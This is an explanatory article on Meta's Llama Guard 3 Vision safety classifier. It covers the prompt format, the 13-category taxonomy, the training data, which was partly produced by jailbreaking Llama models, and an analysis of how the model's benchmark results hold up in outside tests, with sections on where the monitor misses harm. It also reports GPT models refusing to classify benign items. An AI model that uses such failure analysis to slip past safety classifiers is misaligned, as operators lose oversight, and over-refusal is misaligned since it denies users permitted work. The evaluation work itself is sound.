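# Llama Guard 3 Vision: Meta's safety classifier for conversations with images

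## What Llama Guard 3 Vision is and how it was trained

Llama Guard 3 Vision is a safety classifier for conversations that contain an image. Meta released it in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 family of language models. It has 11 billion parameters and open weights, so outsiders can download it and run it on their own machines. It takes a user's message and image, with or without a chatbot's text reply, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", the model adds codes for the kinds of harm involved. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) report in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* that the model catches 92% of the harmful replies in Meta's own test set. In later tests on other data, including one by Meta, the share was far lower. To understand that gap, we need to know what Meta trained the model to call harmful, and on what examples.

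### Guard models and their two tasks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the training. A guard model is a separate model, which can itself be a language model, that labels the messages going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that a guard model need not share the chatbot's architecture or weights, so an operator can use the same guard with several different chatbots.

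Prompt classification means judging the user's message, with its image, before the chatbot answers. Response classification means judging the chatbot's text reply, with the user's message and image as context. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treated these as distinct tasks because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them. Content moderation services at the time, such as Google's Perspective API, did not separate the two tasks, and customers could not change the policies they enforced. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the reply is unsafe, because it counts as criminal planning.

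A guard that processes only text can miss harm that depends on an image. Chi and colleagues give the example of a photo sent with the message "how do I buy this". The words are harmless, so a text-only guard can't distinguish a question about a kettle from one about an illegal machine gun. Replies have the same problem, since the safety of "yes, mix those two" depends on which bottles are in the picture. Even with access to the image, a guard may be unable to identify which of several objects the user means, and for such cases Chi and colleagues recommend classifying the reply.

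Meta had been building text-only guards for about a year before the vision paper appeared. Inan and colleagues made the first Llama Guard, in December 2023, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on English conversations with six harm categories. Llama Guard 2 moved to Llama 3 8B and 11 categories, according to *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a page from the hosting company Featherless. Llama Guard 3 added further languages, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields. Its 8B version is based on Llama 3.1 8B and has 14 categories, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 3 1B is based on Llama 3.2 1B and has 13 categories, without the 8B model's category for abuse of code interpreters. Fedorov and colleagues tested it in English and eight other languages, including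 Vietnamese and Indonesian. The vision model belongs to this third generation. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes as natively multimodal.

### Input and output

Because the guard is a language model, the operator puts the classification task to it as a written instruction. Inan and colleagues gave that instruction four parts, and Chi and colleagues kept all four:

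- The guidelines are a numbered list of harm categories, with or without a description of each.
- The type of classification tells the guard whose messages to judge, the user's or the chatbot's.
- The conversation holds the image and the messages, over one exchange or several.
- The output format asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

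In the template from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 3, the operator switches between prompt and response classification by swapping the word "User" for "Agent", or the reverse, throughout the instruction. The conversation must include both the user's message and the chatbot's reply for response classification, but must omit the reply for prompt classification. The template limits the verdict to the last message from the chosen speaker, so earlier turns count only as context.

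For example, a user might share a photo of a real person and ask "Do you know the person in the image?", and the reply might name someone. To check the reply, the operator supplies the 13 categories, sets the role to "Agent" and includes the photo, question and reply. The correct output is "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S7", the code for privacy. To check the question alone, the operator sets the role to "User" and removes the reply. An "unsafe" verdict would again carry the code S7, but the paper is less definite about whether the question alone is unsafe. Chi and colleagues call identifying people from images a "potential" privacy violation and specify the required label only for a reply that attempts it.

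That rule was new with this model, since the text-only guards did not process images. It applies whether the name is right or wrong. It also covers celebrities, since another of the paper's sample questions is "What makes her famous?" This goes well beyond the written definition of the privacy category, which concerns sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. A film star's name is neither sensitive nor nonpublic. Anyone who labelled test data from the written definition alone would probably mark a reply naming one as harmless and count the guard's "unsafe" as a mistake.

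Inan and colleagues also derive a score from the guard's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and they use the probability of the first output token as the score. An operator can therefore flag messages at a lower probability of "unsafe", such as 30% instead of 50%, to catch more harm but with more false alarms.

### The hazard taxonomy

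The table lists the 13 categories in shortened form. Chi and colleagues define each one in terms of responses, though the model also uses the list to judge users' prompts.

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Enabling or encouraging violence against people or animals |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, threats, drug and weapons offences, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Sex trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
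| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Describing or encouraging the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Verifiably false claims likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; presenting dangerous things as safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive nonpublic information; identifying people from images |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Possible violations of a third party's rights |
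| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Creating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Demeaning people for traits such as race, religion or disability |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | False information about when, where or how to vote |

The list comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that builds benchmarks. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, drew it up over ten weeks, after interviews with 12 civil society experts and a review of more than 25 existing taxonomies. This first draft had 13 categories, but they had written tests for only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate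 weapons, self-harm and hate. Privacy was among the six without tests. MLCommons has since revised the list for version 1.0 of its benchmark, which *AILuminate* (2025) introduces. The new version has 12 categories and treats elections as one kind of specialized advice.

Vidgen and colleagues also wrote their definitions for text. They expected the categories to work for images but had not tested this, and they thought images might need additional ones, such as graphic violence. Meta adopted the 13 categories without adding that one, so a gory photograph with a neutral caption has no obvious place in the list. Under the MLCommons definitions of crime, a reply that only describes a violent crime or states facts about one is out of scope. The reply must enable, encourage or endorse the crime to count. A test set that counts any violent image as harmful would therefore use a different definition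 of harm.

Three categories require knowledge that an 11-billion-parameter model may lack. Whether a statement is defamatory, infringes someone's rights or misstates an election date depends on facts that may be newer than the training data. Chi and colleagues advise operators who care a great deal about these categories to use more complex systems.

### The training data

Meta started with prompts written by people, each paired with an image. Its in-house Llama models then generated replies, some harmless and some harmful. To get the harmful ones, the team used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Either a human or Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest language model at the time, labeled each example. To improve performance and robustness, the team also added text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training set, with dummy images attached. The final set has 22,500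 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification.

Chi and colleagues omit much that would help in judging these data, including the split between human and machine labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the parent models, shows why that split matters. When building the text-only Llama Guard 3, the team found that prompts were much harder to label than replies, for both people and models, and that human labels were slightly better, especially on borderline prompts. It is also unclear how the labelling model handled images. Llama 3.1 405B, as released, accepts only text. Meta had experimentally attached vision components to it, but Chi and colleagues do not explain whether the labelling model had those, a caption, or only the words of the conversation. If it had only the words, its labels would not account for the images, which the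 new guard was meant to assess.

The paper also does not report how many examples carry a dummy image or how the examples divide among the 13 categories. Inan and colleagues published a category breakdown for the first Llama Guard, which showed which categories had few examples. Of its 13,997 prompts, 7,228 were safe, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. For the vision model, the paper states only that the data span every category. The source of the replies also matters, because all the newly generated ones came from Llama models, and a harmful reply from another company's chatbot may look quite different from one that a jailbroken Llama writes.

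### Training

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which the *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision* model card describes as the text-only Llama 3.1 plus an adapter for images. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains how this kind of adapter works. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the patch shows. An extra layer, called a cross-attention layer, follows every fourth layer of the language model and lets it use the patch vectors without first converting the picture to words. In each cross-attention layer, the model computes how relevant each patch is to each position in the text, averages the patch vectors weighted by that relevance, and uses the result to update that position's representation.

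The team then fine-tuned this model on the labelled examples. Fedorov and colleagues give the objective for the Llama Guard family. Write x for the whole input and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the correct output, such as "unsafe", a line break and "S7". Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so the model learns only to predict the verdict, and gains nothing from predicting the conversation itself. Chi and colleagues ran 3,600 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens and one image per prompt. For comparison, Inan and colleagues had trained the first Llama Guard for 500 steps, about one pass through their data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The vision paper gives no batch size, so the number of passes through its data is unknown.

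During training, the team randomly dropped categories from the guidelines and renumbered the rest. For example, privacy is S7 in the full list, but if the guidelines contained only hate (S1), elections (S2) and privacy (S3), the correct output for an example that violates only privacy would be "unsafe" with S3. Without the renumbering, the model could memorise that naming a stranger goes with "S7" and ignore the guidelines. Varying the list teaches it to work with whatever categories the operator supplies.

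For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues also removed categories that an example did violate and changed its label to "safe", which taught the model to ignore harms that the operator had taken off the list. Chi and colleagues mention dropping only categories that an example does not violate. Llama Guard 3 Vision may have learned some of this behavior from its text-only examples, but an operator who deletes privacy from the list so that a chatbot can name celebrities should check that the guard stops flagging those replies.

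Meta's documents give different image sizes. According to the paper, the encoder rescales each image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* model card, as reproduced by Microsoft's Azure service, gives a single size of 224 by 224. The larger figure has 25 times as many pixels, enough of a difference to determine whether small print in a screenshot is legible. It is very likely correct. A version of the card that cites the paper, Meta's *llama-guard-3-11b-vision* on the hosting service Replicate, also gives four chunks of 560. PyTorch's documentation for the base model specifies up to four tiles of 560 or 448 pixels, depending on the weights. The 224 figure may be left over from an earlier stage, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives it as the resolution at which Meta first trained the image encoder.

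### Intended use and licence

Meta optimised the model for English and for one image per conversation, though the conversation may run over several turns. Chi and colleagues warn against using it to classify images alone or text alone, and recommend Llama Guard 3 8B or 1B for text. Meta also states in its documentation that the model does not support images made with generative AI, so a test that relies on them falls outside the supported use.

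The licence also limits who may run the model. Meta does not license the multimodal Llama 3.2 models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with the model.

### Precision, recall, false positive rate and F1

Evaluations of guard models count four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the guard flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it lets through. Four measures follow from these counts:

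- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Because it ignores true negatives, it is sensitive to the proportion of harmful items in the test set. For example, on 1,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, a guard with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 80 harmful messages and 45 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.71. If 500 of the 1,000 messages are harmful, the same guard flags 400 harmful messages and 25 harmless ones, which raises precision to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86. Recall and the false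 positive rate do not depend on the proportion of harmful items, so they are safer to compare across test sets, provided that the items are about equally hard and the labellers meant the same thing by "harmful".

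## Meta's own benchmark results

Chi and colleagues tested the model on an internal Meta test set organised around the 13 MLCommons categories. They compared it with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two general-purpose OpenAI models that accept images. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, the company knew of no earlier safety classifier for conversations about images, so it could not compare the model with one.

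| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| Prompts | GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| Prompts | GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Responses | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| Responses | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| Responses | GPT-4o mini | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

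The table compares the guard with two general-purpose models from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) and plans to end developers' standard access to both models on 14 January 2027.

### Prompts and replies

Llama Guard 3 Vision scores best on every measure when classifying replies. It catches 92% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o catches 79% and wrongly flags 24%.

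Llama Guard 3 Vision misses 38% of the harmful prompts, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wrongly flags almost half of the harmless prompts, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flags more than two thirds, which would make either of them nearly unusable as a filter in front of a chatbot.

Chi and colleagues attribute the guard's weaker results on prompts to ambiguity. When "how do I buy this" comes with an image of several objects, even a human labeller may be unable to tell which one the user means. The chatbot's reply usually makes this clear, because it has to be about one of the objects. In doubtful cases, Llama Guard 3 Vision seems to lean towards "safe" and the GPT models towards "unsafe", so ambiguity alone doesn't determine which kind of mistake a model makes.

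An operator can shift that balance by changing the probability threshold at which the guard flags a message, but the paper gives results for only one threshold. It therefore doesn't show how many false alarms Llama Guard 3 Vision would raise if tuned to catch 84% of harmful prompts, as GPT-4o does. Inan and colleagues avoided this problem for the first Llama Guard by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

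### Scores by category

Chi and colleagues break down F1 by category for replies only.

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.995 |
| Defamation | 0.967 |
| Elections | 0.957 |
| Sexual content | 0.947 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.917 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.894 |
| Intellectual property | 0.849 |
| Privacy | 0.847 |
| Violent crimes | 0.839 |
| Sex-related crimes | 0.797 |
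| Specialized advice | 0.764 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.698 |

Nine of the 13 scores are below the overall F1 of 0.938, and the unweighted average of all 13 is 0.876. This may be because the categories with high scores have more examples, or because of the scoring method, which the paper does not explain. Inan and colleagues had scored the first Llama Guard on one category at a time, listing only that category in the guidelines and treating every other example as a negative, even if it was harmful in some other way. If the model flagged a reply about fraud when the guidelines listed only violent crime, that counted as an error, although the flag would have been correct in ordinary use.

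This matters most for child sexual exploitation. A score of 0.698 could mean that the guard misses many replies in this category, which would be a serious failure. It could also mean that the guard flags them as unsafe but puts them in a similar category, such as sex-related crimes, which would make little difference to an operator who blocks every "unsafe" reply.

The category's small size could also explain the low score, because F1 depends on the proportion of harmful items. If the test set had only 20 harmful replies in the category, a guard that caught 18 of them and raised 13 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.71, despite 90% recall. Without the number of examples in each category, we can't tell how much of the spread reflects the guard's ability.

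The high scores for defamation and elections are surprising because Chi and colleagues caution that these two categories, like intellectual property, may require up-to-date facts. Most likely, the falsehoods in the test set were easy to recognise. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot into smearing a celebrity, the result tends to read like a smear, so a guard can flag it without checking any facts. A plausible but false claim about a recent court case would be much harder to recognise, and the scores are poor evidence that the guard would catch it.

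### Whether the comparison is fair

The GPT models worked zero-shot, with the list of categories but no examples or further training. Llama Guard 3 Vision was trained on 62,534 examples labelled under Meta's policy, including its rule against identifying people in photos. Chi and colleagues do not publish the instructions they gave the GPT models. If these instructions left out that rule, GPT-4o would have lost marks for classifying a reply as safe when it named a film star in a photo.

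The paper also does not explain where the test examples came from. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues randomly split one dataset, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. If Meta did something similar, the test replies came from the same jailbroken Llama models as the training replies, and Llama Guard 3 Vision had been trained on thousands like them.

Results for the first Llama Guard give some idea of how much such familiarity can help. On prompts from Meta's own test set, it had an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, OpenAI's tool was slightly ahead, at 0.856 against 0.847. On ToxicChat, which comes from neither company, Llama Guard fell to 0.626 and OpenAI's tool to 0.588. Since both fell, some of Llama Guard's drop must be due to ToxicChat's difficulty, but its lead over OpenAI's tool also shrank,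 from 0.18 on Meta's data to 0.04. Meta later tested the text-only Llama Guard 3 much as it would test the vision model, on an internal test set with GPT-4 as a zero-shot baseline.

OpenAI's models sometimes declined to classify an example on safety grounds, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which further complicates the comparison. This choice is defensible, since a cautious operator might also block a message that the classifier refused to process. But it raises a model's recall when the example is harmful and its false positive rate when the example is harmless, regardless of how the model would have classified it. The paper does not give the number of refusals.

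Refusals may account for a good part of GPT-4o mini's 68% false positive rate on prompts. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked the model to classify memes as hateful or not, and it refused 144 of 487. The refused memes included a diagram about India that the dataset labels as not hateful. Memes from a hate-speech dataset are an extreme case, but Meta's test set was also full of harmful material.

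GPT-4o also seems to over-flag in a test that Meta had no part in. For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 replies from ten vision-language models to prompts that are unsafe only when text and image are combined. Researchers labelled every reply by hand, and the team then tested several models as automatic judges, with instructions based on the labellers' guidelines. GPT-4o caught 91% of the unsafe replies, but only 19% of its flags were correct. About 4.5% of the replies were unsafe, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the safe ones, which is not far from the 24% in Meta's test.

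Other commercial models did better as judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 had a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.53, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 0.52 on both. Meta therefore chose a fairly weak baseline, at least for replies, and a comparison with Gemini 1.5 would probably have been closer.

Meta has not published the test set, so nobody outside the company can check these results directly. The paper also does not report the size of the test set, which determines how precise the scores are. If the set contained 100 harmful replies, a measured recall of 92% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 96%. With 1,000 harmful replies, the interval would narrow to about 90% to 93%.

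### Precision when harm is rare

The published rates do reveal what share of the test set was harmful. Write h for that share. The guard's correct flags are then h × recall of all items, and its wrong flags are (1 − h) × false positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [h / (1 − h)] × [recall / false positive rate]

For replies, the left side is 0.961 / 0.039, or 24.6, and recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.916 / 0.016, or 57. So h / (1 − h) is 0.43, and h is about 30%. The same steps give about 41% for prompts. Chi and colleagues do not state these shares, which are calculated here from the paper's figures. The rows for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini give the same shares to within a percentage point, which suggests that Chi and colleagues tested all three models on the same examples.

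A rule that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.41 (the share of prompts that are unsafe) and an F1 of 0.58. GPT-4o mini's F1 of 0.643 on prompts is only slightly better. Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.46, far below Llama Guard 3 Vision's 0.938.

Harmful content is far rarer than this in most chatbots' traffic. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied about 777,000 English conversations from 2023, collected from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 3.65% of the users' messages. Visitors to such sites often test a model's limits, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports "very low prevalence"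 in real traffic for the conversations it covers. A harm rate of 1% is therefore a reasonable assumption for an ordinary chatbot.

If 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful, Llama Guard 3 Vision would flag about 92 of them at the rates in the paper, along with about 158 of the 9,900 harmless replies (1.6%). Only 37% of its flags would be right, compared with 96% on Meta's test set. For 10,000 prompts with the same harm rate, it would flag about 62 harmful ones and 515 harmless ones, so 11% of the flags would be right. The table repeats this calculation for other harm rates.

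| Share of messages that are harmful | Correct flags, replies | Correct flags, prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 57% |
| 1% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, derives a general limit from the same relationship. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier's recall must be at least 99 times its false positive rate for at least half of its flags to be right. Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall is about 57 times its false positive rate for replies and 12 times for prompts. Reaching 99 times for replies at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 1.6% to 0.9%.

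How much the false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with a flag. If flagged replies go to a human reviewer, 158 false alarms in 10,000 replies may be acceptable for finding 92 harmful ones. If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, each false alarm interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. An operator who checks both prompts and replies would interrupt between 5% and 7% of harmless exchanges, depending on how often both checks wrongly flag the same exchange.

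These estimates assume that the guard has the same error rates on real traffic as on Meta's test set. The false positive rate might well be lower on real traffic, because test designers often include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, while most real conversations are about everyday topics such as homework or recipes. Recall might also be lower, as it was in the test by Röttger and colleagues and in Meta's later comparison with Llama Guard 4.

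## Results on later test sets and the comparison with Llama Guard 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4 and compared it with the older guards on an in-house test set. The published figures imply that Llama Guard 3 Vision caught about 31% of the harmful replies in conversations with one image. Three research teams outside Meta have since tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on other data and found average F1 scores from 29% to 73%.

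### Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 replaces both the text-only Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. According to Meta's model card, as reproduced on Hugging Face, it has 12 billion parameters and comes from Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose mixture-of-experts model. Some of Scout's layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert that processes every token, sixteen routed experts, and a router that chooses which routed experts process a given token. Meta removed the routers and routed experts, which left a much smaller model with ordinary layers, and then trained it as a safety classifier without further pretraining.

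Llama Guard 4 also handles images differently from Llama Guard 3 Vision, which uses extra cross-attention layers to give a text model access to the picture. Llama Guard 4 uses early fusion, in which image patches and text tokens form one sequence and pass through all the layers together. Meta cuts each image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. A conversation can contain several images. Most of the multi-image training examples had two to five, and Meta tested mainly with three.

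Llama Guard 4 accepts text in the same eight languages as Llama Guard 3 8B, but Meta advises using English for text that accompanies an image. It adds a text-only category, S14 (abuse of code interpreters), to the Vision model's 13. Its training data combines the sets used for Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision with new multi-image and multilingual examples. The combined data has about three text-only examples for every example with images.

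Llama Guard 4 appears to be Meta's latest guard for images as of December 2026. The menu on Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists Llama Guard 4 beside the company's newer Muse models and shows no successor to it.

### Meta's 2025 comparison

The card gives Llama Guard 4's scores and how much each differs from an earlier model's score. The earlier model is Llama Guard 3 8B in the two text rows and Llama Guard 3 Vision in the two image rows. Subtracting the differences gives the earlier models' scores, which may be off by a point because of rounding.

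| Test data | Llama Guard 4: recall | False positive rate | F1 | Earlier guard: recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | 41% | 10% | 35% |

All figures are for response classification. Those in the English and image rows are averages over categories S1 to S13, with each category weighted equally.

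On single images, Llama Guard 4 caught 10 percentage points more of the harmful replies than Llama Guard 3 Vision without raising more false alarms, but it still missed 59% of the harmful replies. The 20-point gap in the multi-image test is harder to interpret, because Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image and Meta gave it the last one. Even so, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught more harmful replies in that test (41%) than in the single-image test (31%), where it had the whole conversation. The multi-image examples were probably easier, perhaps because the text of the reply was often enough to show the harm.

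In 2024, Chi and colleagues reported a recall of 91.6% and a false positive rate of 1.6% for the same model on the same task. Meta does not explain the difference, but its published figures make some explanations unlikely.

Equal weighting of the categories can account for only a little, since it would have lowered the 2024 F1 by about six points.

A smaller share of harmful replies would also lower F1. The 2025 recall and F1 on single images imply that Llama Guard 4 had a precision of about 35%, and hence that about 11% of the replies were harmful, compared with 30% in 2024. These estimates are approximate because the average of 13 F1 scores is not the same as the F1 computed from average precision and recall. But at the 2024 error rates, Llama Guard 3 Vision would still have an F1 of about 0.90 on such a set, and the share of harmful replies does not affect recall.

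A different probability threshold could not be the cause either, because it would move recall and the false positive rate in the same direction. Here recall fell by two thirds while the false positive rate rose more than fivefold, so the guard was worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. Meta scored only the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, so naming the wrong category did not lower the guard's score.

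The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the test examples and their labels. If the 2024 test set came from the same jailbroken Llama models as the training data, it was unusually easy for this guard. The 2025 set may contain replies from other models, or labels from a revised policy. Meta may also have collected examples that the older guards were known to get wrong, as developers often do when they build a successor. In that case, 31% would understate how well the Vision model does on typical replies. The new set seems hard in general. Llama Guard 4 was trained partly on the Vision model's training data and reached only 41%, and the text-only Llama Guard 3 8B missed about a third of the harmful replies in English.

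Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. At the 2025 rates, Llama Guard 3 Vision would flag 31 of the harmful replies and 891 harmless ones, so about 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 37% at the 2024 rates.

### Three tests from outside Meta

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used seven tasks from public datasets to test ten existing guards that accept images. The guard judges a prompt with its image in three of the tasks, a reply in two, and an image with no text in the other two. The team also ran four text-only tasks.

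*SingGuard* (2026), a paper from the AI Security Lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, reports eight scores on seven public datasets of conversations with images. Wang and colleagues also used three of these datasets, BeaverTails-V, SPA-VL and VLGuard, in their tests.

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 2,000 conversations with chatbots that write out their reasoning before answering. The guard receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and has to flag the conversation if any part is harmful, even if the final answer is safe.

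| Average F1 | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | Testers' own guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, seven tasks with images | 28.7% | 45.1% | 79.7% |
| The same, without the two image-only tasks | 40.1% | 54.2% | 83.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, four text-only tasks | 71.7% | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| *SingGuard*, eight scores | 41.0% | 50.3% | 90.9% |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2,000 conversations | 73.3% | 79.6% | 93.1% |

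Each paper introduces a new guard, so its authors had a reason to want older guards to look weak. But Llama Guard 3 Vision also scored below models the testers had no stake in. It came last of the ten existing guards on the seven tasks, while GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a smaller model from another team, averaged 75.6%. Llama Guard 3 Vision also came last in Ant Group's test, below even Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model that averaged 64.9%.

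The two papers also report similar scores on the test sets they share. Both give Llama Guard 3 Vision an F1 of 34.4% for its verdicts on BeaverTails-V replies. Its scores are 35.6% and 34.2% on VLGuard, and 40.3% and 42.7% on SPA-VL replies. The two papers' scores for Llama Guard 4 on the same three sets match to within about a point. The low scores on these sets are therefore unlikely to be due to a mistake in running the models.

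Wang and colleagues gave their own guard an advantage over the others. It outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, and they used validation data to choose a separate cut-off between safe and unsafe for each dataset. The other guards had to use their built-in verdicts. This seems to have made little difference to the new guard's results. A version that output one of five safety levels instead of a continuous score averaged about 78% across the seven image tasks and four text tasks, compared with 80% to 81% for the full system. Llama Guard 3 Vision might gain more from a tuned cut-off, especially if it leans towards "safe" as it did on prompts in Meta's 2024 test, but the paper does not report that comparison.

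### Why the averages differ

Most of the gap between 28.7% and 41.0% comes from the two image-only tasks, on which Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of zero, meaning that it correctly flagged no harmful images. Meta had warned against using the model on images alone, so these tasks are weak evidence of how well it performs in its intended use. Without them, its average in the tests by Wang and colleagues rises to 40.1%, almost the same as Ant Group's figure.

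Ant Group also ran image-only tests on six other datasets, where the model averaged 47%. Its scores ranged from 83% on pornography to 0.25% on photos of weapons. Part of this spread probably comes from Meta's policy, which covers sexual content and help with making illegal weapons but has no rule against a picture of a gun. The zeros that Wang and colleagues reported are harder to explain. The model also scored zero on the image-only part of their own benchmark, and the three zeros suggest that the input format matters a great deal when there is no message to judge.

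The F1 of 73.3% from Xiang and colleagues is much higher, but a rule that flagged every conversation in their test would score 70%, because about 54% of the conversations count as harmful. Llama Guard 3 Vision's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 66.7%, compared with 54% for that rule. Together, its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about 85% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and also flagged about 55% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). In Meta's 2025 test, the same model missed most of the harm and raised fairly few false alarms.

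The way Xiang and colleagues built the set may explain the false alarms. They started from harmful questions and jailbreaks, so even the conversations they labelled safe are often about something dangerous. In these, the chatbot may discuss the danger at length in its reasoning before refusing, and Meta does not describe any training on such reasoning. Some of the images came from image generators, which Meta does not support, and some of the questions had no image.

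### Text, prompts and replies

On the four text-only tasks, Llama Guard 3 Vision averaged 71.7%, 12 points behind the best guard in the table. On the five tasks that combine images and text, it was more than 43 points behind the same guard. The model therefore does better on text alone, where Meta recommends its other guards, than on the conversations with images it was built for. The text and image tasks use different examples, and the text ones may be easier or closer to Meta's policy. Still, the result is consistent with a model that detects harmful language reasonably well but is much worse at recognizing how an image changes the meaning.

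The outside tests also do not reproduce the model's higher scores on replies than on prompts. In 2024, its F1 was 93.8% on replies and 73.3% on prompts. Wang and colleagues found an F1 of 37.9% for prompts and 34.4% for replies on BeaverTails-V, and 52.5% and 40.3% on SPA-VL. Ant Group reported 55.5% and 22.7% on the MMDS dataset. Differences in the share of harmful items could account for some of this. But if replies were as easy for the model as the 2024 results suggest, its F1 on replies should not be below 50% on all three datasets.

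### Different definitions of harm

Meta left other companies' guards out of its 2025 comparison because they typically follow different safety policies, which Meta believes rules out a direct comparison. Chi and colleagues had compared the Vision model with GPT-4o the year before. Meta's objection applies equally to the outside tests, where its guards are judged by other people's definitions of harm.

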